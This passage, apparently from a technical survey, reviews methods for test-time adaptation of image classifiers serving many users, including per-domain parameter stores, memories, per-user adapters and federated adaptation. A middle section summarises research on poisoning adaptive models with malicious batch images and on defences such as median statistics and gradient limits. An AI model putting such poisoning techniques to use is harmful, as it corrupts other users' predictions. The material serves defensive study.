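The paper also offers a proof that misalignment is inevitable. It treats the original parameters $\theta$ and two adapted versions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ as independent draws from one normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Each coordinate of $\theta_1 - \theta$ and $\theta_2 - \theta$ then has variance $2\sigma^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2$, which gives a similarity of about 0.5 in high dimensions. The measured similarity of 0.69 is better evidence than this proof, because real adapted parameters start at $\theta$ and usually move only a short way from it, so they are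 far from independent of it.

### A router for every layer

MoETTA gives each image its own choice of normalization parameters. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector. MoETTA freezes the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of the layer normalization and adds $N$ small sets of corrections, called experts, which all start at zero. A router averages the image's patch vectors into one vector $\bar{h}$, turns it into a probability $p_i$ for each set, and picks the most probable:

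$$y = (\gamma + \gamma_k)\,\hat{x} + (\beta + \beta_k), \qquad k = \arg\max_i\, p_i(\bar{h}).$$

Nearly every normalization layer has its own router, so two photos can use the same parameter set in one layer and different sets in the next. Because the sets contain only scales and shifts, a server can still process 64 images with 64 different choices in one batch. MEMO could not do this because it updated the weights separately for each image.

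MoETTA trains the sets and the routers together with an entropy loss. As in EATA, it skips uncertain images and gives confident ones more weight. Picking the most probable set would normally block the gradient from reaching the router, so MoETTA multiplies the chosen set by its probability $p_k$ divided by a copy of $p_k$ that is treated as a constant when computing gradients. This factor equals 1, so the prediction stays the same, but the router still receives a gradient.

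Entropy alone gives the router little reason to use more than one set. A set that happens to receive many images early on improves first and may then attract even more. Fan and colleagues counter this with a balancing term,

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i P_i,$$

where $F_i$ is the share of the batch's images that go to set $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that set. With three sets, if every image goes to the first with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the term is 2.4. If the images spread evenly, it is 1. $F_i$ is a count and has no gradient, so the term works by lowering the probability of each set in proportion to its current use.

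The table shows accuracy in percent on three mixtures, in shuffled batches of 64:

| Network | Mixture | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | MGTTA | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 55.52 | 63.20 | 64.28 | 66.20 | 67.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | potpourri | 54.18 | 60.99 | 61.99 | 62.98 | 65.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | potpourri+ | 55.92 | 62.28 | 63.17 | 64.35 | 66.15 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-C | 54.81 | 58.88 | 64.50 | – | 67.40 |
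| ConvNeXt-B | potpourri | 53.91 | 58.23 | 62.69 | – | 65.70 |
| ConvNeXt-B | potpourri+ | 55.69 | 59.69 | 63.94 | – | 66.68 |

Tent gains almost 8 points on the first mixture, which confirms that one shared correction can help substantially. MoETTA adds another 4 points. The next-best method, MGTTA, uses a network trained beforehand on extra clean and shifted images to produce good updates. MoETTA needs no such preparation, and its lead over MGTTA grows from 1.0 point on corruptions to 2.1 points on the more varied potpourri.

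MoETTA took 2.47 times as long to run as plain inference, compared with 2.26 times for Tent, which adapts a single set of parameters. Most of the extra time therefore comes from adaptation itself rather than from keeping several sets of parameters.

### What the separate sets contribute

Without the balancing term, MoETTA's accuracy on mixed ImageNet-C fell to 26.27%, less than half the unadapted model's accuracy. It fell to 28.69% when all the images in a batch had to use the same set, and to 22.38% when Fan and colleagues removed the extra sets.

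The last figure greatly overstates the value of separate sets, because MoETTA's learning rate is too high for a single set. Tent alone dropped from 63.1% to 53.6% when its learning rate was doubled to match MoETTA's. EATA is a better comparison because it filters images similarly and ran at a learning rate tuned for it. Compared with EATA, the separate sets add about 3 points.

Some of this gain doesn't depend on learning a good router. When Fan and colleagues blocked the entropy gradient, so that only the balancing term trained the routers, accuracy was 65.17%, still above EATA's. Even a router with random weights tends to send similar images to the same set.

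Having several experts does not guarantee success, though. BECoTTA, an older method whose experts are small low-rank matrices, scored 61.57% with the transformer, below Tent. With ConvNeXt on potpourri, it averaged 28.28% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points.

An operator may find it hard to choose MoETTA's settings. Fan and colleagues used 9 sets of parameters on ImageNet-C and 11 on the two larger mixtures, and also changed the weight of the balancing term. They compared these settings by accuracy on labelled test images, which a running service doesn't have, although they report that accuracy varied little over a range of values. Their streams also contain the same mixture from the first batch to the last, so they don't show what happens when a new kind of photo arrives after the sets have settled.

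### Prompts matched by feature statistics

DPCore stores prompts and leaves the network's weights alone. A prompt here is a group of eight extra vectors, 6,144 numbers in all, which the system inserts among the patch vectors of a transformer. Zhang and colleagues train it to give the batch's features the same mean and standard deviation as those of 300 unlabelled training images:

$$d = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_t(p) \rVert + \lVert \sigma_s - \sigma_t(p) \rVert.$$

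With each prompt $p_j$, the system saves the feature statistics $\Gamma_j$ that the batch had before any prompt changed them. When a new batch with statistics $\Gamma$ arrives, it blends the stored prompts according to how close their statistics are:

$$p_w = \sum_j w_j\, p_j, \qquad w_j \propto \exp\big(-d(\Gamma, \Gamma_j)/\tau\big).$$

The system then checks whether the blend reduces the distance between the batch's features and the training features to 80% of its original value. If it does, for example by reducing the distance from 10 to 7, the system refines the blend with one training step and moves the stored prompts towards the result, each in proportion to its weight in the blend. If it doesn't, for example because the distance only falls from 10 to 9, the system learns a new prompt from scratch and adds it to the store.

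The method works because it stores prompts and reuses them for similar batches. On ImageNet-C with the domains in a fixed order, the source model had an error of 55.8%, and using one prompt for all domains reduced it to 50.8%. Using a new prompt for every batch reduced it to 48.3% but took more than 11 times as long as Tent. Reusing stored prompts reduced it to 39.9% and took 1.8 times as long as Tent. When the domains switched irregularly, the error with stored prompts rose only to 42.1%, while Tent's rose from 51.0% to 57.1%.

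The match depends on statistics of the whole batch, which don't describe any single user when the batch comes from 62 users. When DPCore computed them from one image at a time, it did worse than the source model. Zhang and colleagues restored most of the accuracy, with an error of 41.2%, by collecting 64 images before each update, but on a busy server those images would again come from a mix of users.

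### A reservoir of adapted models

*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) stores one set of adapted parameters for each domain it detects, and can be used with different adaptation methods. A separate, frozen VGG-19 network describes each batch by how much the channels in the network's early layers vary, which mostly reflects texture and other low-level properties. If this description is too far from all the stored ones, the system adds a new set of parameters, which starts as a copy of the stored set that gives the most confident and varied predictions on the batch.

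The system updates only the closest entry on each batch. To make predictions, it averages the parameters of all entries, weighted by closeness. This method suits abrupt changes because they make the descriptions easy to tell apart, so one entry gets almost all the weight. Gradual changes were harder, and averaging helped more with them.

The benefit comes when domains return. Vray and colleagues ran through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C 20 times with a ResNet-50 and measured these errors:

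| Method | First pass | Twentieth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 62.6% | 99.5% |
| Tent with reservoir | 62.6% | 58.2% |
| ETA | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| ETA with reservoir | 59.8% | 53.1% |
| EATA | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| EATA with reservoir | 58.0% | 51.0% |

The reservoir made almost no difference on the first pass, but by the twentieth it had lowered EATA's error by 5 points and kept Tent from collapsing. These gains come from large amounts of data. At the usual 5,000 images per corruption, each entry would have learned from up to 100,000 images by then.

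Switching to stored parameters also gave lower error than resetting. On the twentieth pass through CIFAR-100-C, the error was 32.2% with periodic resets, 31.2% with resets at detected domain changes, and 28.4% with switching. Unlike a reset, switching keeps what the system learned about a returning user's domain.

The reservoir increased EATA's computing time by about 30%. Like DPCore, it assumes that all the images in a batch share a domain.

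### Storing images instead of parameters

RoTTA, the method of Yuan and colleagues, keeps 64 recent test images and trains on those instead of on the current batch. It was an answer to streams in which images of one class arrive together. The memory divides its places equally among the predicted classes, so a run of dog photos mostly replaces other dog photos. Each image has a score that rises with its age $A$, counted in images since it entered, and with the entropy $U$ of its prediction:

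$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}} + \frac{U}{\log C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The image with the highest score leaves first. The first term is 0.5 for a new image and 0.73 after 64 more have arrived, so a confident old image can outlast an uncertain new one.

RoTTA's memory greatly reduced its error on correlated streams. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 25.2% with the memory and 47.1% when the method trained directly on the stream, compared with 43.5% for the source model. But the memory doesn't separate domains, and all its images train the same model. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, Vray and colleagues saw RoTTA's error rise from 67.3% to 99.4%.

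In *One Pool Is Not Enough*, Tseng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide such a memory into up to five groups of 64 images. They describe each image by the mean and variance of its colour channels and put it in the nearest group, or start a new group if none is close enough. Every training step draws equally from all the groups, so a common kind of image can't crowd out the others. This lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 65.3% to 60.3% with PeTTA, a method designed for recurring domains, but only from 68.3% to 67.5% with RoTTA.

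Increasing a single pool from 64 to 320 images hardly changed accuracy. Grouping images by a network's features instead of by pixels raised the error on CIFAR-100-C from 33.0% to 43.3%, probably because such features group images by class.

Tseng and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.96 points over 12 combinations of method and dataset. One combination improved by 12.13 points, and without it the average is 2.1. On CIFAR-10-C, their rule for choosing the number of groups allows only one group, so the gains of 2.1 to 2.8 points must come from something other than grouping, perhaps the revised score for replacing images.

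These memories balance the training of one shared model, so they can't give users A and B opposite corrections. They also keep users' actual pictures on the server. According to Maharana and colleagues, the usual rules for continual adaptation forbid or severely restrict replaying earlier data.

### New users, wrong matches and growing stores

The methods treat an unfamiliar user differently, and they also differ in how much they can store:

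| Method | What it stores | How it finds a match | Unfamiliar images | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoETTA | normalization parameters | router, per image | go to an existing set | 9 or 11 sets per layer |
| DPCore | prompts | feature statistics, per batch | get a new prompt | none |
| ReservoirTTA | adapted parameters | texture statistics, per batch | get a copy of an existing entry | fixed maximum |
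| Multi-cluster memory | images | colour statistics, per image | start a new group | 5 groups |

A new user whose photos resemble another user's can benefit immediately from the parameters saved for that user. In DPCore, a prompt trained on Gaussian noise gave an error of 40.4% on shot noise, close to the 39.9% from a prompt trained on shot noise itself. On low-contrast images, however, the same prompt raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%. DPCore's check on the feature distance should catch many such mismatches, whereas MoETTA must always use at least one of its saved sets of parameters.

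How often the match has to be right depends on the cost of a mistake. Take the invented figures from the break-even example, in which a model scored 66% with the right adaptation, 55% with the previous user's and 60% with none. If a fraction $q$ of the matches are correct, separate states beat the source model when

$$66q + 55(1-q) > 60,$$

or $q > 0.45$. This leaves out the damage to the store. If user B's photos go to user A's slot, they also train it, and in the dog and cat example they would push A's shift from +1 towards collapse. User A would then come back to a ruined state, even though the system had kept one especially for A.

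A store without a size limit can fill up with duplicates. DPCore held 14 prompts after the 15 corruptions appeared in a fixed order, but 25 after the same corruptions switched irregularly. In experiments by Vray and colleagues, DPCore's trainable parameters came to 1.053% of the network, or roughly 150 prompts, while a reservoir of the same kind of prompts held 16. Over 20 passes, DPCore's error rose from 40.2% to 46.0%, while the reservoir's fell from 38.0% to 33.7%.

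A method that limits the number of entries or groups must choose what to give up when it reaches the limit. Vray and colleagues found that the error on CIFAR-100-C stopped improving at about 16 entries, close to the number of corruptions, but a service can't count its domains in advance. When Tseng and colleagues made room by merging the smallest group, the error was 36.7%, worse than the 35.8% of an undivided memory. The smallest groups hold the rarest kinds of images, so this rule takes separate groups away from the users who most need them. Merging groups created consecutively worked best, with an error of 33.0%, but it assumes that images arriving close together are similar, which isn't true when requests from different users alternate.

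*Class-aware Domain Knowledge Fusion and Fission for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that learns separate knowledge for new domains and merges stored knowledge to keep the number of extra parameters constant. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 5.1 points higher than DPCore's.

### When the service knows the user

If users have accounts, the rule $r(x)$ can look up the sender, so it never matches an input to the wrong account, even in a mixed batch. Storage is not much of an obstacle. The normalization parameters of a ViT-B/16 come to about 40,000 numbers, or 160 kilobytes, so a million users would need 160 gigabytes.

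The shortage of data per user remains. One solution is to split the correction into a part that everyone shares and a personal part that gains influence as photos arrive:

$$\theta_u = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{shared}} + \frac{n_u}{n_u + N_0}\,\delta_u,$$

where $n_u$ is the number of photos from user $u$. This borrows the weighting that Schneider and colleagues used for normalization statistics. With $N_0 = 16$, a user with four photos would get 20% of the personal correction, and one with 64 photos would get 80%.

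Knowing the user also helps with cases like the blurry photo of a husky or a wolf, where the right answer depends on the sender. A service that keeps each user's class frequencies $p_u(y)$ can correct the prediction:

$$p_u(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_u(y)}{p_s(y)}.$$

Here $p_s(y)$ is the frequency of class $y$ in the training data. But the service would have to estimate each user's class frequencies from its own predictions. If it often mistakes a dog owner's huskies for wolves, it will overestimate how common wolves are in that user's data and make the mistake more often.

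The developer can also prepare the model for this situation. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues train on data grouped by user, and each training step imitates deployment. The model receives $K$ inputs from one user without their labels, adapts to them, and only then makes the predictions that count. Training minimizes the error after adaptation:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),\, y_k\big)\right], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \ldots, x_K;\, \phi).$$

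Here $g$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its loss, and $h$ is the adaptation procedure, which has its own learnable parameters $\phi$. In one version, a small network turns each input into a vector, and the classifier receives the average of these vectors as a description of the user. The service only has to store that average for each account, and adapting to a new user takes no gradient steps.

Unlike entropy minimization, this kind of meta-training uses labels to reward adaptation that reduces errors, though only for users in the training data. The developer therefore needs labelled examples from many different users.

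### Small adapters and federated adaptation

For large models, a common way to store a personal correction is a low-rank adapter. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices that belong to user $u$:

$$W_u = W + B_u A_u.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapting 128 such matrices would take 8.4 million numbers per user, or about 17 megabytes at two bytes each.

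The server doesn't have to build a separate $W_u$ for each user. For an input $x$, it computes $Wx$, the largest part of the computation, for the whole batch at once, and then adds $B_u(A_u x)$ for each user. The adapters still take up memory on the graphics card. At 17 megabytes each, adapters for a million users would fill 17 terabytes of storage, so the service would have to load them as requests come in.

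Federated adaptation moves the work to the users' devices. Each device adapts its own copy of the model and sends back the change in the weights, and the server averages the changes:

$$\delta = \sum_u \frac{n_u}{\sum_v n_v}\,\delta_u.$$

The photos stay on the device, and users with little data can benefit from everyone else's. Averaging parameters across users helps when they need similar corrections, as the clients in Alfarra and colleagues' work may have. If user A needs +1 and user B needs −1, the average is 0, so neither gets any correction. A system can avoid this by averaging most parameters and keeping the rest, such as the normalization layers or an adapter, separate on each device.

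### Language models and adaptation through the prompt

A language model can learn something from a user's unlabelled text that a classifier can't learn from unlabelled photos. The text contains its own answers, because the model can predict each word from the words before it and then compare its prediction with what the user wrote. A personal adapter can be trained on

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

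where $w_t$ is the $t$-th word. This teaches the model the user's vocabulary and style. It doesn't show whether the model's answers to that user's questions were correct.

Often no training is necessary. The service can keep notes about a user, or some of the user's earlier messages, and place the relevant ones in front of each new request. The model then computes

$$p_\theta(y \mid m_u, x),$$

where $m_u$ is the stored text and the weights $\theta$ are the same for everyone. Unlike DPCore's prompts, which consist of trained numbers, $m_u$ is ordinary text. The next request brings different text, so an abrupt change of user leaves nothing behind in the weights. A user can also read the notes and delete a wrong one, which is hardly possible with a correction spread over millions of parameters.

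The model has to process a user's notes again with every request, unless the server saves and reuses the intermediate results. If a service adds 2,000 words of notes to each of 100 requests per second, that is 200,000 extra words per second. The model's input length is also limited, so the system has to choose which notes to include, and it can choose badly. A mistaken note affects that user's later requests until someone removes it, much as a bad update does in online adaptation.

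The 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues treats normalization layers, hidden states, prompts, adapters and external memory as parts of a system's state that can change during use. It contrasts such changes with using more computation on a request, for example by sampling several answers or calling a tool, which typically has no effect after the request is finished. Sampling several answers for one user therefore shouldn't affect the next user's answer.

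Niu and colleagues also distinguish both from a slower approach, in which a provider collects signals from use and later trains on them offline. This puts corrections from many users into shared weights, but the provider can test the new version before releasing it. There is no time for such a test when the model is updated between two consecutive requests.

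## How one user's inputs can damage another user's predictions

When a service adapts its model to incoming photos, one user's photo can change another user's prediction. Photos in the same batch can affect each other's predictions through shared normalization statistics, but this effect ends with the batch. A photo can also change the model's weights, which affects all later users.

A frozen model with stored statistics avoids both shared batch statistics and updates that carry over between users, and so does a method like MEMO that resets after each image. A network with layer normalization that keeps its updates avoids the shared statistics, but one user's inputs can still affect later users' predictions through those updates.

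Honest users already distort the shared statistics for one another when their images differ enough. An attacker who designs images to distort those statistics can do much more damage.

### Malicious images in a test batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, describe an attacker who adds a few images to a batch. These images shift the batch statistics so that the model misclassifies a victim's unaltered photo. They assume a powerful attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch, but can't alter those images or access the training data.

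In each batch of 200 images, Wu and colleagues picked a victim image and a wrong label at random. The attack succeeded if the model gave the victim image that exact label. These are some of the success rates, for corruptions of medium severity:

| Test set | Malicious images | Batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
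| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The malicious images were designed to exploit only the shared statistics, which probably explains why they worked slightly less well against Tent, which also changes the model's weights. In another test, 20 malicious images designed to cause as many errors as possible raised the error rate on the other 180 ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0% when the model used batch statistics.

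An operator might not notice an attack on a single victim. On CIFAR-10-C, an attack designed to spare the other users succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on their images by only about 2 points.

The attack is much harder for an outsider, who would have to see the victim's photo, compute matching images and get them into the same batch in the few milliseconds the server takes to fill that batch. An insider with access to the weights and the requests may have easier ways to do harm.

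As a defence, Wu and colleagues blended the batch statistics with the stored ones. With a weight of 0.6 on the stored statistics, each image in a batch of 200 contributes 0.2% of the mean instead of 0.5%. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images began to fall only above this weight. They also tried source models trained to withstand manipulated images, and used only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack had the most effect. Blending the statistics in the earlier layers and using only stored ones in the last few cut the attack's success rate by about 50% for an ordinary model and 40% for one trained to withstand manipulated images, with a negligible loss of accuracy. But an attacker could still succeed by adding more images.

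### An attacker who sees less

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such studies overstate the danger. In its setup, the attacker knows the original model, which may be public, but not its current weights, and can't see what other users send. The attacker also shares the stream with ordinary users and gets no extra queries for trial runs. The attacker therefore keeps a private copy of the model and adjusts it to imitate the service's answers.

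This attack targets the carried weights. Su and colleagues spread malicious inputs evenly through the stream and measured the error on ordinary users' images. The table shows the highest error that any of the tested attacks caused:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
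| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

The attack by Wu and colleagues lost most of its effect under these rules. A version modified for an attacker who can't see other users' images raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0%.

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. That is fair for CoTTA and ROID, which both average their weights in some way, but hard to accept for Tent, whose error on CIFAR-10-C rose by 54 points even though the attacker knew much less. On ImageNet-C, all the adapted models still made fewer errors under attack than the source model, but the source model misclassified 82% of the images.

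Damage to the weights can also outlast the attack. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that in one test, after the malicious inputs stopped, ordinary inputs restored accuracy only partly, to 64.47%.

### Photos of things the model doesn't know

A user can do similar damage without meaning to. Suppose someone uploads photos of deer to a classifier that has no class for deer. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model spreads them over the classes it has, such as horses and dogs. Tent then raises the probability of whichever class is most probable, and this update also affects predictions on other users' photos of horses and dogs.

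*Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the damage with a vision transformer on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. The table compares accuracy on known classes when the stream contained only those classes and when half its images came from unknown classes with the same corruptions. OSTTA, UniEnt and DOCO were designed to handle unknown classes.

| Method | Known classes only | Half unknown |
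|---|---|---|
| Source model | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Tent | 58.1% | 22.4% |
| EATA | 59.9% | 52.9% |
| DPCore | 61.7% | 54.1% |
| OSTTA | 58.2% | 56.2% |
| UniEnt | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| DOCO | 60.6% | 61.5% |

Tent's accuracy depended heavily on what the unknown images showed. It was 3.8% when they were close-ups of textures and 55.3% when they came from SSB-Hard, a set of unfamiliar classes that are hard to tell from the known ones.

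*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) introduced OSTTA and describes itself as the first study of adaptation with unknown classes. OSTTA compares the model's confidence in its original answer before and after adaptation. If confidence falls, the answer was probably wrong or the class unknown, so the method leaves the image out of adaptation. Ranking predictions by this change in confidence placed a correct one above a wrong one 89% of the time, compared with 58% for confidence alone.

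UniEnt, from *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), scores each image. The scores form two peaks, one for known classes and one for unknown classes, and the method fits a normal distribution to each. It then lowers prediction entropy for images it classifies as known and raises it for the rest.

DOCO, the method of Yang and colleagues, compares an image's features $z$ with the classifier's weight vector $w_c$ for each class:

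$$d(z) = 1 - \max_c \cos(z, w_c).$$

It splits the batch into two clusters by this distance and treats the closer one as known. Like DPCore, it learns a small prompt that aligns the batch's features with the training data, but it uses only the images treated as known. An extra loss preserves the similarities between these images, so that a batch of cats and dogs isn't forced to match the whole training set. The system then applies the prompt to the supposedly unknown images too, removing the effect of the corruption so that it is easier to tell whether the object itself is unfamiliar.

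DOCO always forms two clusters, so it sets some images aside even when all the classes are known. This seems to do little harm, judging by its 60.6% on known classes. Like DPCore, DOCO also assumes that all the images in a batch have the same domain, which is a more serious problem for a shared server. In a mixed batch, a known object from an unusual camera may look like an unknown class.

### How well the filters work

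Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested the filters by mixing CIFAR-10-C images with equal numbers of corrupted house-number photos, which belong to none of the ten classes. With its own filter, UniEnt rejected 77.0% of the house numbers but correctly classified only 68.5% of the CIFAR-10-C images. OSTTA rejected 52.6% and correctly classified 52.0%. SAR, which filters by entropy but wasn't designed for unknown classes, rejected only 9.0% of the house numbers and correctly classified 81.9% of the CIFAR-10-C images.

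Li and Shelhamer also compared mixed batches with separate batches of known and unknown images. They conclude that unknown images do much more harm in mixed batches, but their figures don't clearly support this when the share of unknown images is the same. OSTTA's accuracy was 40.6% with no unknown images. When 75% of the images were unknown, it was 35.0% with mixed batches and 35.1% with separate ones, while UniEnt's was 32.4% and 32.5%. Images in a separate batch can't affect the statistics of the known ones, so for these two methods most of the harm probably comes through the weights carried over between batches. If so, the system would have to keep suspicious images out of the updates as well as put them in their own batch.

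A model cannot learn from the images a filter rejects. These may include images from the users who most need adaptation, since heavy corruption also makes the model uncertain. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, added entropy filters of different strictness to Tent. A moderate filter rejected 40% of the images and gave an average accuracy of 62.9% on ImageNet-C, while a stricter one rejected 69% and gave 59.4%. With the stricter filter, accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 53.9%, the same as the source model's, so adaptation did not improve accuracy on those images.

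Recent methods try to reject fewer useful images. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) adds a second, more stable filter to limit the errors of the first. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines filtering with prototypes that it maintains during adaptation.

Filters offer less protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can design images that pass. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, found that malicious images tended to have low entropy and small gradients, so they looked reliable by the criteria of both ETA and SAR. When 20% of the images in a batch were malicious, so were at least 15% of the images that passed the filters.

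Su and colleagues got better results by combining defences. Their attack, which used images that the model misclassifies with high confidence, raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C to 54.1%. An entropy filter reduced the error to 46.2%, adding consistency training on augmented copies reduced it to 24.0%, and averaging the weights over time brought it to 20.2%, almost as low as Tent's error without an attack. But averaging makes the model slower to adapt to each new user, and an attacker who knows about these defences might get around them.

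### Medians instead of means

Park and colleagues protect the shared statistics by replacing the batch mean with the median. If a channel has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the mean becomes 22 but the median stays at 3. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious, while a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount.

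MedBN, their method, still computes the variance as an average, now of squared distances from the median:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mathrm{median})^2.$$

In the example, the attacker's value raises the spread from 2 to 1,883, which would shrink the honest values almost to zero. The guarantee for the median therefore doesn't extend to the whole layer. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but substantially lowered accuracy.

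MedBN nevertheless worked well in their experiments, even though the attacker knew which defence was in use. With 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, it reduced the attack's success rate against a chosen victim from 97.8% to 0.4% for a model using batch statistics. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the rate from 83.9% to 19.2%.

Without an attack, MedBN raised the error from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C and from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C. The error may rise more for users with unusual images than these averages show, because a median discounts an honest minority just as it does an attacker. In the earlier example, user A had mean +2 and sent 90% of the images, while user B had mean −2. Ordinary batch statistics put B's mean at −2.3 after normalization. If the activations follow normal distributions, the batch median is about 1.86, and MedBN puts B's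 mean at −2.4, slightly further from the 0 that B needs. MedBN also does not address the carried weights.

### Limits on each input's influence

To protect the weights, a system can limit how much each image contributes to an update. If an image's gradient $g_i$ is longer than a limit $C$, the system shortens it to length $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)}.$$

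Suppose four images push a parameter by +100, −1, −1 and −1. Their sum is +97, so the first image determines the direction. Limiting only the size of the total update would make the step smaller but leave the direction unchanged. If the system instead limits the size of each image's push to 1, the sum is −2 and the parameter moves in the direction of the other three images.

Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer that kept its updates throughout. Limiting each image's contribution to the update raised Tent's accuracy from 60.8% to 64.9%, while limiting the whole update gave at most 59.8%. EATA, which already has filters, gained only 0.1 points. The limit helped with ordinary difficult images, but these streams contained no attackers, so the results don't show whether it would stop an attack.

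The limit doesn't stop a patient attacker either. With 64 images per batch and a learning rate $\eta$, one image can move the weights directly by at most $\eta C/64$, but an attacker who places an image in every batch can push in the same direction each time. After 1,000 batches, the total could be 1,000 times as large. Averaging the weights with those of the source model after each step would keep the total from growing indefinitely. But the same limits apply to honest users' images, including those that need a large correction.

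### Whether the weights reveal other users' data

If one user's image can affect another user's prediction, the prediction may also reveal something about the image. When someone sends the same photo twice, a frozen model gives the same answer both times, but an adaptive model can give different answers, depending partly on what other people sent in between.

Li and colleagues raise this as a privacy risk. They point to attacks on trained models that revealed whether a particular example was in the training data, or even reconstructed examples. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown. Li and colleagues don't recover any images from an adapted model, and nobody seems to have shown yet that one user can obtain another's data this way.

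Their remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much any one input can change the probability of an outcome. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two streams that differ in one image. An adaptation procedure $A$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

To achieve this, the system limits each image's gradient as above and adds random noise to every update. Replacing one image can change the sum of the gradients by at most $2C$, so enough noise hides the change. The method excludes batch normalization because it lets each image affect the gradients of the others.

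With $\epsilon = 1$, an outcome can become at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Tent's accuracy at this setting was about 58.5%, which is 2.3 points lower than without privacy but still above the source model's 55.0%. With $\epsilon = 10$, accuracy was 62.1%, better than ordinary Tent, but an outcome can become about 22,000 times as likely. The fairer comparison is with Tent using the gradient limit but no noise, which scored 64.9%, about 6 points higher than with $\epsilon = 1$.

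The guarantee covers each image rather than each person, so a user who uploads 500 photos has weaker protection than one who uploads a single photo.

### Isolation between users

A service with accounts can avoid these problems by keeping separate statistics and adapted weights for each account and using them only on that account's photos. An attacker can then harm only their own predictions, and someone who uploads photos of deer doesn't affect predictions for other users' photos of horses. However, the service can't use one user's photos to improve predictions for the next, so new and occasional users get little adaptation.

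Keeping several sets of parameters doesn't isolate users if the system chooses a set by how the image looks, as MoETTA and DPCore do. An attacker can send images that resemble the victim's so that the system selects the same parameters. A service with anonymous users can isolate them by resetting its parameters after every image, but then it no longer adapts online.

If the service adds a correction that all accounts share, an attacker could use it to damage other users' predictions. To limit this, the service could add up the gradients from all of an account's images in a batch and apply the limit $C$ to their sum, so that sending more images in the batch wouldn't raise the limit. An attacker with many accounts could get around this, so it would work only if accounts are hard to obtain.

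## Measuring adaptation before and during deployment

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a service with many users would gain from adaptation. Most experiments use batches from a single domain, and many restore the source model whenever the domain changes, which a service can do only if it knows where one user's images end and another's begin. Test sets usually contain every class equally often. SHOT, a method from 2020, benefits from this because it trains the model to spread its predictions over all classes, which would be wrong for a user who photographs only dogs. Many papers also don't report how the learning rates were chosen, and in most tests the next batch arrives only after the model has finished adapting.

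*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark study, found that settings are very hard to choose because each update depends on the batches that came before it. The benefit of adaptation also varied greatly with the source model. No method could handle every common type of shift, even under its best conditions. The benchmark includes covariate shift and changes in class frequencies and in misleading correlations. For example, most cows in the training photos may stand on grass, while a user's cows stand on a beach. A model that relies on the background may be confidently wrong about these cows, and lowering the entropy of its predictions would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

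### Choosing settings without labels

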